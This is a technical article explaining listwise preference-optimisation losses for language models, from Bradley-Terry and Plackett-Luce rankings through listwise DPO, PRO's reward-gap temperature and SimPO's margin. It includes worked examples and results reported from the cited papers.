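# Listwise preference optimisation for generative models using Plackett-Luce rankings

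## Pairwise comparisons, full rankings and the training losses built on them

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for fine-tuning generative models such as chatbots and image generators. It raises the probability of outputs people prefer and lowers the probability of those they like less. It usually comes late in training, after a language model has learned to imitate a very large body of text, good and bad. Imitation alone gives developers little control over what the model produces. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know that the misconception exists, but it should not repeat it in half of its answers on the subject.

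Preference optimisation trains a model on comparisons, in which a person or a program looks at several outputs for one input and judges which are better. Rafailov and colleagues point out that these relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Each output being compared is called a *candidate*, and K is the number of candidates per input. The model being trained is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. It is a probability distribution π(y | x) over outputs y given an input x.

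Most methods learn from pairs of candidates, but collecting judgements on more than two at a time is quicker. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how labellers for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt to speed up the work. Ranking nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons, and the labeller reads the prompt only once. When a program does the judging, extra candidates add even less work, because the program only has to score each one and sort.

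Human verdicts are noisy. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used four-way comparisons of generated text and agreed with one another only about 60% of the time. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A training loss therefore needs a model of choice that allows for disagreement by turning the quality of the candidates into probabilities of different verdicts.

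### From one choice to a full ranking

For two items the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which Ernst Zermelo had studied in the 1920s. Every item i has a positive weight w(i), and the probability that a judge prefers i to j is i's share of the two weights. It is convenient to write the weight as the exponential of a *score* s(i), which may be any real number:

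$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{w(i)}{w(i)+w(j)} = \sigma\big(s(i)-s(j)\big), \qquad w(i)=\exp s(i)$$

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. An item of weight 5 beats an item of weight 3 with probability 5/8. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it.

The Plackett-Luce model extends this to a ranking of any length by treating the ranking as a series of choices. The judge first picks the best item from the whole set, each item having a chance equal to its share of the total weight. The judge then sets that item aside, picks the best of the rest in the same way, and carries on until one item remains. If y(1) is the candidate in first place, y(K) the one in last place and s(k) the score of the candidate ranked k, the probability of the whole ranking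 is the product of the probabilities of the separate choices:

$$P\big(y(1)\succ y(2)\succ \dots \succ y(K)\big)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\exp s(k)}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}\exp s(j)}$$

Each factor is a softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities that sum to one. The last factor always equals 1 because only one item remains. When K = 2, the product therefore reduces to the first factor, which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

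Take three items with weights 5, 3 and 2. The first has a chance of 5/10 of coming first. If it does, weights 3 and 2 remain, and the second item takes second place with probability 3/5. The ranking 1, 2, 3 therefore has probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The same arithmetic gives all six possible rankings:

| Ranking | First choice | Second choice | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 5/10 | 3/5 | 0.300 |
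| 1, 3, 2 | 5/10 | 2/5 | 0.200 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 3/10 | 5/7 | 0.214 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 3/10 | 2/7 | 0.086 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2/10 | 5/8 | 0.125 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2/10 | 3/8 | 0.075 |

Item 1 ranks ahead of item 2 in the first, second and fifth rows, whose probabilities add up to 0.625. The Bradley-Terry model gives the same probability, 5/8, for the two items alone. The two models agree in general, because under the Plackett-Luce model the probability that i ranks ahead of j is w(i)/(w(i) + w(j)), whatever else is in the list.

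One way to generate a Plackett-Luce ranking is to draw an independent exponential waiting time for each item, with a rate equal to the item's weight, and rank the items from shortest wait to longest. Whether item i ranks above item j then depends only on their own two waiting times, not on any other item's.

The Plackett-Luce model is named after a statistician and a mathematical psychologist. R. Duncan Luce, the psychologist, set out a theory of single choices in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959). His choice axiom holds that the odds of picking one item over another do not depend on what else is on offer. Plackett, the statistician, defined probabilities over all the orderings of a set of objects in *The Analysis of Permutations* (1975) and applied them to election voting data. Because Luce's axiom covers only single choices, deriving the Plackett-Luce family requires a second assumption,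 Luce's Ranking Postulate, as Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen note in *A new axiomatization of Luce's model of choice and ranking*. Roughly, the postulate is that people rank items by choosing the best, then the best of the rest, and so on.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The property in Luce's axiom is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the ratio of the probabilities of choosing i and j is the same in every set that contains both. This assumption simplifies the mathematics but is sometimes false.

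The economist Gérard Debreu raised the standard counterexample to Luce's model in 1960, and *Debreu's choice model*, an article in the journal *Theory and Decision*, restates it. A traveller is equally likely to choose a car or a blue bus. Then a red bus becomes available, identical to the blue one except for its colour. The car should keep its probability of 1/2, and each bus should have 1/4. Luce's model instead gives all three 1/3, because the car and the blue bus must keep their even odds and the red bus has the same weight as the blue.

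Generated text is prone to the red bus/blue bus problem, since almost any answer has rewordings that a reader would value equally. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and collected short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. Simulated annotators (GPT-4 under two different instructions) preferred an informative answer about 70% of the time. The researchers then trained a small reward model, a network that learns to score answers, to predict these choices. When each training example held one answer of each kind, the model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs, but when each held one short answer and three informative ones, its accuracy fell below 50% and it tended to score the short answers higher.

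The arithmetic is the same as in the bus example. The one short answer gets about 30% of the choices, and three nearly interchangeable informative answers split the other 70%, or about 23% each. A model that assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives can fit these shares only by giving the short answer the highest weight of the four.

This was one prompt with a deliberately lopsided mix of candidates, and the annotators named only a favourite. Full rankings give better results on the same idealised population. Suppose 30% of people rank the short answer first and 70% rank it last, below three interchangeable informative ones. The Plackett-Luce weights that best fit those rankings give the short answer about a quarter of the weight of an informative one. These weights put the answers in the right order but overstate the preference, implying that an informative answer beats the short one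 in about 80% of direct comparisons, when the true figure is 70%. Splitting the same rankings into pairs and fitting the Bradley-Terry model recovers 70% exactly. Xu and colleagues suggest conversion into pairs as a possible remedy, but warn that it may have its own flaws.

*Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (Nagpal, 2025) raises a related concern from medical statistics. The Plackett-Luce formula has the same form as the one statisticians use to fit the Cox proportional hazards model, a standard model of survival times that assumes the ratio between two patients' risks stays constant over time. The matching assumption about preferences fails when people are divided, and Nagpal expects the Plackett-Luce model to misestimate preferences on polarising subjects. Both objections concern judges who want different things, so they have less force when one fixed formula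 ranks every list.

### From a reward to a loss on the policy

The scores so far have belonged to the items. To train a policy, the scores have to come from the policy itself, and the method that made this popular is Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO. The older route, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Developers first train a reward model r(x, y) on the comparisons. They then use reinforcement learning to push the policy towards outputs with high reward, while a penalty keeps it close to a frozen copy of the starting model, the *reference model* π_ref. In symbols, the second stage looks for the policy that maximises

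$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that this problem has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference model and multiplies the probability of every output by a factor that grows with its reward:

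$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The normaliser Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one, but it is a sum over every possible output, which is why nobody uses this formula directly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models work in), there are about 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens.

DPO turns the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

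$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The reward is now a quantity that anyone can compute from two models, plus a term that nobody can compute. But the second term depends on the input x alone, so it is the same for every candidate. In the Bradley-Terry model only differences between scores count, and the term drops out. What remains is the DPO score, or implicit reward:

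$$s(k)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y(k)\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y(k)\mid x)}$$

Here π_θ is the policy with its trainable parameters θ. A candidate has a positive score if the policy has become more likely to produce it than the reference model was, and a negative score if it has become less likely. The pairwise DPO loss is the negative log-probability of the observed verdict:

$$L_{\mathrm{pair}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s(1)-s(2)\big)\Big]$$

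A training step on this loss raises the probability of the better candidate relative to the worse one. The step is large when the current scores put the pair in the wrong order and small when they put it in the right order by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

The same cancellation works for a ranking of any length. At stage k of the Plackett-Luce product, candidates k to K remain, and the reward of each is its DPO score plus β log Z(x). Exponentiating turns the extra term into a common factor, Z(x) to the power β, which appears once in the numerator and once in every term of the denominator:

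$$\frac{Z(x)^{\beta}\exp s(k)}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}Z(x)^{\beta}\exp s(j)}=\frac{\exp s(k)}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}\exp s(j)}$$

This holds at every stage, however many candidates the judge has already set aside, because all of them answer the same input. (Candidates for different inputs would bring different normalisers, and the trick would fail.) The negative logarithm of the product is the listwise DPO loss:

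$$L_{\mathrm{list}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\Big(s(k)-\log\sum_{j=k}^{K}\exp s(j)\Big)\right]$$

The sum stops at K − 1 because the last stage contributes nothing. For K = 2 it is the pairwise loss again.

In the three-item example, suppose the policy's current scores correspond to weights 5, 3 and 2, and the observed ranking is 1, 2, 3. At the first stage, a training step raises the score of item 1 by 0.5, which is one minus its probability of being ranked first, and lowers the scores of items 2 and 3 by their probabilities, 0.3 and 0.2. The second stage raises item 2 by 0.4 and lowers item 3 by 0.4. In total, item 1 rises by 0.5, item 2 rises by 0.1 and item 3 falls by 0.6, with each change multiplied by the learning rate. The actual changes in probability can differ from what these score changes imply, because the neural network shares its parameters across all candidates.

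Rafailov and colleagues derived the listwise form in an appendix but ran no experiments with it. All their tests used pairs, and covered film reviews, summaries of Reddit posts and single-turn dialogue, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In summarisation, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO's output beat the human-written reference about 61% of the time, against 57% for the reinforcement-learning method PPO at its best setting. The results that made DPO popular therefore support the pairwise loss, but the derivation shows that the listwise loss is equally legitimate if people's rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model. The derivation also allows other scores, such as the one used by SimPO, a later method that does without the reference model.

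The listwise loss is older than DPO and was first developed for search engines. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2007), in *Learning to rank*, argued that a system that ranks documents should train on whole lists, because ranking is a task about lists and pairwise methods do not account for this. A year later Xia, Liu and colleagues (2008), in *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank*, proposed minimising the negative log-probability of the correct list under the Plackett-Luce model, and named the method ListMLE, after maximum likelihood estimation. They proved that the loss leads to the right ordering in the limit of unlimited data, under conditions on how the true rankings behave. They also showed that the loss is convex in the scores and that its computation time grows linearly with the length of the list.

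Xia and colleagues wanted to minimise the number of lists the system orders wrongly. That count is useless for training because it jumps when items swap places and is flat everywhere else, so they used the Plackett-Luce loss as a smooth substitute rather than to model noisy judges. This interpretation suits rankings that a program produces by sorting items on a cost function, since these may involve no randomness for the model to describe.

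### What a ranking holds beyond its pairs

A ranking of K items implies K(K − 1)/2 pairwise preferences, which is 6 for four items and 36 for nine. The ranking and the full set of pairs record the same judgements, since either can be rebuilt from the other. The K − 1 pairs of neighbouring items are enough to determine the rest, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

The difference arises when a loss treats the pairs as separate observations, because the model it implies then assigns some probability to combinations of results that no ranking can produce. Four items have 24 possible rankings, but six independent comparisons have 64 possible combinations of results, and the other 40 contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. With the weights 5, 3 and 2 from the earlier example, three independent Bradley-Terry comparisons would produce a cycle about 21% of the time.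 They would give the ranking 1, 2, 3 a probability of 0.268, compared with 0.3 under the Plackett-Luce model.

Treating the pairs as separate also caused practical trouble for InstructGPT. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, their reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each response turned up in as many as K − 1 separate updates. They cured this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in a single training step and dividing the loss by their number:

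$$L=-\frac{1}{K(K-1)/2}\sum_{i<j}\log\sigma\big(s(i)-s(j)\big)$$

Here the scores are those of a reward model, with items numbered by rank as before. The division also keeps prompts with more responses from dominating training simply by generating more pairs, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Grouping the pairs saves computation too, because the network needs one pass per response instead of one per pair, and the sigmoids then take very little compute. A listwise loss needs the same K passes, so its linear scaling is no great advantage over grouped pairs.

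*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares fitting a reward model to full rankings with fitting it to the pairs within them. It assumes that the true reward is a linear function of known features and that judges follow the Plackett-Luce model. Both methods converge on the right answer, but with enough data the full-ranking estimate has the smaller variance, which follows from a general result about maximum likelihood. In simulations with lists of four and nine items and between 10 and 500 samples, the full ranking gave smaller errors than pairs as the number of samples grew, and the difference was larger for the longer lists. For small samples, the proven error bound for the full ranking gets worse as K, the number of items in each list, grows, while the bound for pairs does not. Zhu and colleagues suspect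 that their analysis was too loose.

The simulated judges in that study followed the Plackett-Luce model by design, but real judges may not. The relevant lists are also short, because people struggle to compare many items at once; Zhu and colleagues cite a recommended maximum of seven. Experiments are needed to determine whether the statistical advantage carries over to trained models.

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) raises a stronger doubt about how much a learner gains from longer lists. Under the Plackett-Luce model, a learner could show a judge a list of K/2 copies of item A and K/2 copies of item B, and get K/2 independent comparisons from one answer. In theory, this cuts the number of questions a learner must ask by a factor that grows with K. But a person who has decided that A is better than B is unlikely to decide again for each copy, and the paper concludes that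 the apparent gain may be an artefact of the model.

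## Preference Ranking Optimization for text, with gaps set by reward scores

Rafailov and colleagues derived the listwise loss but did not train a model with it. A month later, Song, Yu and colleagues (2023) were the first to put the idea into practice. In *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, they trained a language model directly on rankings with a loss of Plackett-Luce form. To build their method, PRO, they extended a reward model's pairwise loss to compare the best response with all the others, then repeated that comparison down the ranking. They had not started from the Plackett-Luce model and were surprised that their loss matched its formula.

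PRO scores a response by the average log-probability of its tokens:

$$s(k)=\frac{1}{|y(k)|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y(k)|}\log\pi_\theta\big(y_t(k)\mid x,\,y_{<t}(k)\big)$$

Here |y(k)| is the number of tokens in the response and y_t(k) is the token in position t. Dividing by the length keeps a long response from scoring badly just because it has more tokens. The score uses no reference model, so training does not need to keep a second network in memory, but the score also does not measure how far the policy has drifted from its starting point.

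Two months earlier, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had used the same score in *RRHF*. Their loss combines a pairwise term, which penalises each wrongly ordered pair by how far the worse response's score exceeds the better one's, with a supervised term on the best response. They left out the margin used in earlier work on summarisation, which grew with the distance in rank, because results were good without it and tuning it took time.

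The basic PRO loss is the listwise loss L_list with the average log-probability in place of the DPO score, plus a supervised term like RRHF's:

$$L_{\mathrm{PRO}}=L_{\mathrm{list}}+\lambda L_{\mathrm{SFT}}$$

L_SFT is the negative log-probability of the top response, the standard loss for training a model to imitate text. Song and colleagues included it to keep the writing fluent. They set its weight λ to 0.05(K − 1)², which is 0.05 for two responses and 0.8 for five.

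### The dynamic temperature

The loss above uses only the order of the responses. If the second response is nearly as good as the first and the last is dreadful, the first stage still treats both simply as losers. Song and colleagues wanted a light penalty for the near-tie and a heavy one for the bad response, so they brought in the numbers r(k) that a separate reward model gives to the responses. At stage k, they divide the score of each lower-ranked response j by a temperature, the inverse of the reward gap:

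$$T_k(j)=\frac{1}{r(k)-r(j)}\quad (j>k),\qquad T_k(k)=\min_{j>k}T_k(j)$$

Dividing by the inverse of the gap is the same as multiplying by the gap. The leading response has the smallest temperature at its stage, so it gets the largest multiplier. With only two responses, both get the same multiplier and the ranking loss becomes −log σ(g(s(1) − s(2))), where g is the reward gap. A gap of 4 therefore quadruples the difference s(1) − s(2), and a gap of 0.5 halves it.

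Suppose the reward model gives responses A, B and C the scores 3, 2.5 and 1. At the first stage A leads B by 0.5 and C by 2, so the temperatures are 2 for B, 0.5 for C and 0.5 for A itself. Suppose also that the policy currently gives all three an average log-probability of −0.5, a typical token probability of about 0.61. The first stage then pushes the scores as follows, before the learning rate:

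| Response | Reward | Multiplier | Push with the temperature | Push without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2 | +1.51 | +0.67 |
| B | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.26 | −0.33 |
| C | 1.0 | 2 | −0.49 | −0.33 |

At the first stage, B and C would get the same downward push without the temperature, but the temperature makes C's nearly twice as large as B's. At the second stage, B's reward is 1.5 higher than C's, and the temperature increases the upward push on B and the downward push on C from 0.5 to 0.75 each.

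However, the formula can penalise a near-tie more heavily than a worse response, which is the opposite of what it was designed to do. If the average log-probability is −1.5 instead of −0.5 (a typical token probability of about 0.22), the first stage pushes B, the near-tie, down by 0.41 and C by only 0.17. Log-probabilities are negative, so B's small multiplier moves its score closer to zero and gives it a bigger share of the softmax. In this example, B gets the lighter penalty only while the typical token probability is above about 0.4.

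The unequal multipliers also make a response's weight change from stage to stage, so the loss is no longer the likelihood of a Plackett-Luce model, which gives each item one fixed weight. They also make the upward push on A larger than the combined downward pushes on B and C, whereas the plain loss balances them exactly. With three or more responses, the temperature therefore also acts a little like extra supervised training on the better ones.

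### Tests on helpful and harmless dialogue

Song and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, and took some of their training text from ChatGPT in 2023. The absolute scores are therefore a poor guide to current systems, but the comparisons between versions of the loss are still informative.

The data came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations in which human annotators had chosen the more helpful or more harmless of two responses, with about 161,000 pairs for training. To make longer lists, the researchers added responses from other language models, and a reward model then re-ranked the whole list. Human choices therefore supplied the rankings of two, and a program supplied all the longer ones. A different reward model graded the results, on a scale that runs from 0 to 100 in the table:

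| Training method | Two responses | Three, one from Alpaca | Three, one from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, best response only | 48.8 | 57.7 | 63.8 |
| RLHF | 48.9 | 57.3 | 58.7 |
| RRHF | 52.3 | 55.4 | 63.1 |
| DPO | 52.8 | 59.3 | 64.1 |
| PRO | 55.4 | 58.7 | 68.0 |

Alpaca is a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. ChatGPT scored 68.5 on the same test, so PRO brought a 7-billion-parameter model almost to ChatGPT's score.

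With two responses, the ranking is just a single pair, so PRO's 2.6-point lead over DPO must come from the score, the temperature, the supervised term or the tuning. PRO was far ahead on harmlessness (63.0 against 54.4) but slightly behind on one of the three helpfulness sets. When the list included an Alpaca response, DPO scored higher overall. The largest gain in the table came without a ranking loss. Adding one ChatGPT response and imitating the best of the three raised the supervised score by 15 points, and PRO added about 4 more.

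Song and colleagues then extended the lists to five responses. Longer lists generally gave better results. Extra responses from ChatGPT kept helping, but a second and third from Alpaca added little. Variety also seemed to help, since at length four, lists with one response from Alpaca and one from Curie, a weaker GPT-3 model, did better than lists with two from Alpaca. These tests do not isolate the effect of length, because longer lists also contained more text from other models. In addition, λ was sixteen times larger for five responses than for two, so training also put more weight on imitating the top-ranked response.

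Adding the policy's own responses to the lists lowered the reward score by 1.2 points on the human pairs and by 1.3 on the lists with Alpaca responses, but raised it by 0.4 on the lists with ChatGPT responses. In the simplest version, the policy overfitted the reward model that ranked the responses, so the researchers had to bar the policy's new responses from first place.

Human judges favoured PRO less clearly than the automated evaluators did. Song and colleagues compared PRO, trained on the human pairs, with the responses that annotators had preferred in the original data. GPT-4 favoured PRO in 55% of cases and the original in 41%. Three human annotators called 56% of the comparisons a tie, favoured PRO in 22.5% and favoured the original in 21.25%. This looks much more like a draw than the significant preference for PRO that Song and colleagues report. No human evaluated the models trained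 on longer lists.

### Removing the parts one at a time

The ablations, in which Song and colleagues removed parts of the loss and retrained, are more revealing than the main results. Each cell gives the reward score, followed in brackets by BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference text:

| Version of PRO | Two responses | Three, one from Alpaca | Three, one from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
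| Full | 55.4 (21.5) | 58.7 (22.1) | 68.0 (23.1) |
| First stage only | same as full | 58.1 (21.1) | 67.8 (22.8) |
| No temperature | 55.0 (21.4) | 58.4 (21.3) | 68.4 (23.0) |
| No supervised term | 53.3 (9.9) | 59.7 (18.3) | 67.8 (21.8) |
| Neither | 46.2 (5.1) | 32.3 (2.1) | 43.2 (6.3) |

Keeping only the first stage makes the loss depend on which response is best but not on the order of the others. Doing so lowered the score by 0.6 points in one setting and 0.2 in the other. The test is weak, because with three responses the only information lost is which of the bottom two is better, but it gives little evidence that the full ranking produces the gains.

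Removing the temperature alone made almost no difference, and with ChatGPT responses the score went up slightly. Removing both the temperature and the supervised term made the results much worse. On the lists with Alpaca, the result was worse than LLaMA with no preference training, which scored 38.9 with a BLEU of 13.1. Song and colleagues suggest that the two parts have similar effects, since the temperature reduces the penalty on responses that are nearly as good as the best, and the supervised term adds weight to the best one.

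The reward score can also rise while the text gets worse. When the researchers removed the supervised term on the human pairs, the harmlessness score rose from 63.0 to 67.2 while BLEU fell from 12.1 to 6.9.

### Limiting the damage to low-ranked responses

*Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment* (2023) gives a more specific explanation for the temperature's effect. Wang, Li and colleagues, including Feifan Song, the first author of the PRO paper, generated eight worked solutions to each of 1,000 grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset and had ChatGPT rate every solution out of ten. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the resulting rankings and measured how many test problems it solved.

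Ordinary supervised training gave 20.8% accuracy. Adding PRO's ranking loss lowered this to 18.7% with the temperature and 7.2% without it. The researchers then blocked the part of the training signal that lowers the scores of worse solutions, so that the loss could only raise the scores of better ones. Accuracy rose to 25.8% with the temperature and 25.4% without it, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. At least on this task, most of the temperature's benefit came from limiting the damage the loss does when it lowers the scores of low-ranked responses.

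Pushing down the worse responses is harmful because the model wrote them itself, and a solution with one wrong step is still mostly sound arithmetic and grammatical English. Without a temperature, PRO's loss gives the better of two responses odds of nine to one only when a typical token of the worse response is nine times less probable than a typical token of the better one. If the ratings differ by 4 points, the temperature produces the same odds at a factor of only 1.7, so the pressure to push the worse response down eases much sooner.

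Wang and colleagues' other measurements fit this account. After PRO training, the model scored correct solutions above incorrect ones 87% of the time, up from 69% after supervised training alone, but it solved fewer problems.

Three years later, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, found a similar failure when they used PRO as a baseline for training models to answer in languages other than English. Each list held a good and a bad response in the target language and the same two in English, in an order fixed in advance. The PRO loss they give has a supervised term but no temperature. With Llama-3-8B in Chinese, the PRO-trained model's answers beat those of the supervised starting model only 25% of the time, against 62% for the researchers' own method, a weighted pairwise loss. With Mistral-7B in Swahili, the figures were 7% and 52%. Only the pairwise method uses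 a reference model in its scores, so the gap cannot be attributed to the ranking loss alone. Neither this result nor the comparison of ranking losses by Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, tests the temperature, since the first omits it and the second treats PRO as plain ListMLE.

### Reward gaps in 2026

*Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) also uses reward gaps to adjust a preference loss. It identifies the same weakness in the pairwise loss that Song and colleagues saw in the listwise one. The size of a training step depends only on how wrong the model's probability is. A pair of nearly equal solutions that the model ranks wrongly can therefore outweigh a pair that differs greatly in quality but for which the model's probability is near one half. To correct this, the paper multiplies each pair's loss by a function of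 the reward gap. This is simpler than PRO's temperature, which acts inside the softmax and so also changes how big a lead the better response needs before the loss becomes small.

*ReAlign* (Yan and Li, 2026) reuses PRO's stages and temperature almost unchanged, but for recommendations instead of text. Its model selects and orders items for a user, and each candidate is a complete list. A reward model scores a pool of these lists by estimating how far down the user will scroll and how much value each item will bring.

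Yan and Li's main change is to standardise the rewards, because PRO's temperature depends on the reward model's scale. If the scores in the earlier example were 300, 250 and 100 instead of 3, 2.5 and 1, every multiplier would be a hundred times larger, although the judgement would be the same. Yan and Li subtract the pool's mean reward from each score and divide by the pool's standard deviation before they measure the gaps. Both versions of the example then give first-stage gaps of about 0.59 and 2.35. They also set a minimum gap, because PRO's formula divides by zero when two candidates tie.

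Standardising causes a problem that the temperature was meant to avoid. It preserves the relative sizes of gaps within a pool but removes differences in scale between pools. Rewards of 3, 2.995 and 2.98 give practically the same standardised gaps as 3, 2.5 and 1, so a pool of near-identical lists produces contrasts as sharp as a pool with real differences.

Yan and Li tested the parts of their method on KuaiRand, a dataset of short-video viewing. They used NDCG, a measure of ranking quality that gives more weight to the top of the list and has a maximum of 1. Training on the reward model's judgements raised the score from 0.8305 to 0.8551, or to 0.8527 when the rewards were not standardised. ReAlign also has a second loss, which matches the model's probabilities for the lists to a softmax of their standardised rewards. Training with that loss alone gave 0.8544, so the PRO-style loss added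 only 0.0007.

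## Extending SimPO to full rankings with a margin that grows with rank distance

PRO uses a reward model's scores to decide how far apart two responses should be. A simpler option is to choose one margin before training and apply it to every comparison, as *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) does for pairs. *Improving Consistency in Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Through Preference Optimization* (Azevedo, Achaji and colleagues, 2025) extends the SimPO loss to full rankings, with a margin that grows with the number of places between two candidates.

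### The pairwise loss

SimPO, short for Simple Preference Optimization, scores a response by the average log-probability of its tokens, as PRO and RRHF do, and multiplies the result by β:

$$s(k)=\frac{\beta}{|y(k)|}\log\pi_\theta(y(k)\mid x)$$

This score omits the reference model, and Meng and colleagues give two reasons. First, the omission reduces training time by about 20% and memory use by about 10%, compared with a standard DPO implementation on Llama-3-8B. Second, a chatbot generates text from the policy alone, whereas DPO's score measures how much a response's probability has risen relative to the reference model. A response can therefore outscore another and still be less probable. Among the training pairs that a DPO-trained model scored in the right order, almost half had average log-probabilities in the wrong order.

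The loss is the pairwise loss with a target margin γ subtracted from the difference:

$$L_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s(1)-s(2)-\gamma\big)\Big]$$

Suppose the better response's reward is 1 higher than the worse response's. Without a margin, the loss is 0.31 and the pair's gradient weight is 27% of its maximum. With γ = 1, the loss is 0.69 and the weight is 50%. The margin therefore makes a pair contribute more to training after the policy has put it in the right order.

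To make training data for models that could already follow instructions, Meng and colleagues sampled five responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model called PairRM, and kept only the best and the worst. A ranking of five responses contains ten pairwise comparisons, so this method uses one of the ten and discards three responses that they had already generated and scored.

### What the margin contributes

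Meng and colleagues removed the margin and the length normalisation one at a time. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with its own. The win rates are corrected for length because GPT-4 Turbo tends to favour long answers.

| Training loss | Mistral-7B, base | Mistral-7B, instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
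| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 19.1 |

Length normalisation matters most. Without it, the models wrote long, repetitive text, and their average log-probability rose strongly with response length. The margin's effect is less consistent. It accounts for most of SimPO's lead over DPO on the base model, but on the instruct model it adds 1.2 points, which is within the sampling error. The tuned margin was 1.6 for the base model and only 0.3 for the instruct model, so removing it was a much smaller change for the instruct model.

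Increasing the margin through γ helped the policy order more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 first rose and then fell. The log-probability of the better responses also dropped. The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so a policy can reduce it by making both responses less probable, provided the worse response's score falls more.

Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. The better response leads by exactly γ when the geometric mean of its token probabilities is exp(γ/β) times the other's. This factor ranges from 1.13 to 2.23 across the four main setups. In a later experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the researchers used β = 10 and γ = 3. Despite the larger γ, this is looser than their earlier setting of β = 2.5 and γ = 1.4, with a factor of 1.35 instead of 1.75.

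In that later experiment, a stronger reward model re-ranked the same kind of data, and SimPO's win rate rose from 44.7% to 53.7%. DPO's rose from 40.3% to 48.2%, so DPO with the better labels beat SimPO with the worse ones. Both losses also made the model worse at arithmetic. The released Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from which both runs started, scored 68.7% on GSM8K, but accuracy fell to 55.7% after SimPO and 54.5% after DPO, even with the better labels. Adding a supervised term to SimPO, like the one in PRO, brought GSM8K accuracy back up to 64.1% but cut the AlpacaEval 2 win rate to 41.4%.

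### A derivation from maximum entropy, and its failure online

DPO came with a derivation and SimPO did not. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, supplied one. They replace the penalty for leaving the reference model with a bonus for entropy, H(π), which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible outputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]+\alpha\,H(\pi)$$

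The best policy for this objective is DPO's solution without the reference model:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\alpha}\Big),\qquad r(x,y)=\alpha\log\pi^*(y\mid x)+\alpha\log Z(x)$$

As in DPO's derivation, the Z(x) term cancels, which leaves the score α log π(y | x). This score gives a pairwise loss under the Bradley-Terry model and the listwise loss L_list under the Plackett-Luce model.

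Neither of these losses contains the division by length or the margin. Çağatan and Akgün say that both are practical additions that do not follow from the derivation. Azevedo and colleagues also leave out the division by length, so the margin is the only part of their ranked loss without this theoretical backing.

If SimPO solves the entropy objective on a fixed dataset, the same objective might also work online, where the policy writes new responses throughout training and a reward model scores them. Çağatan and Akgün tested this by training three Pythia models (a family of open models built for research) of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Training with the usual penalty was stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. With the entropy bonus, the models overoptimised at that rate, so their reward scores rose while their summaries got worse. At a tenth of the rate, the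 smallest model improved, but it did about as well with no entropy bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat its starting point, even when that lower rate was halved.

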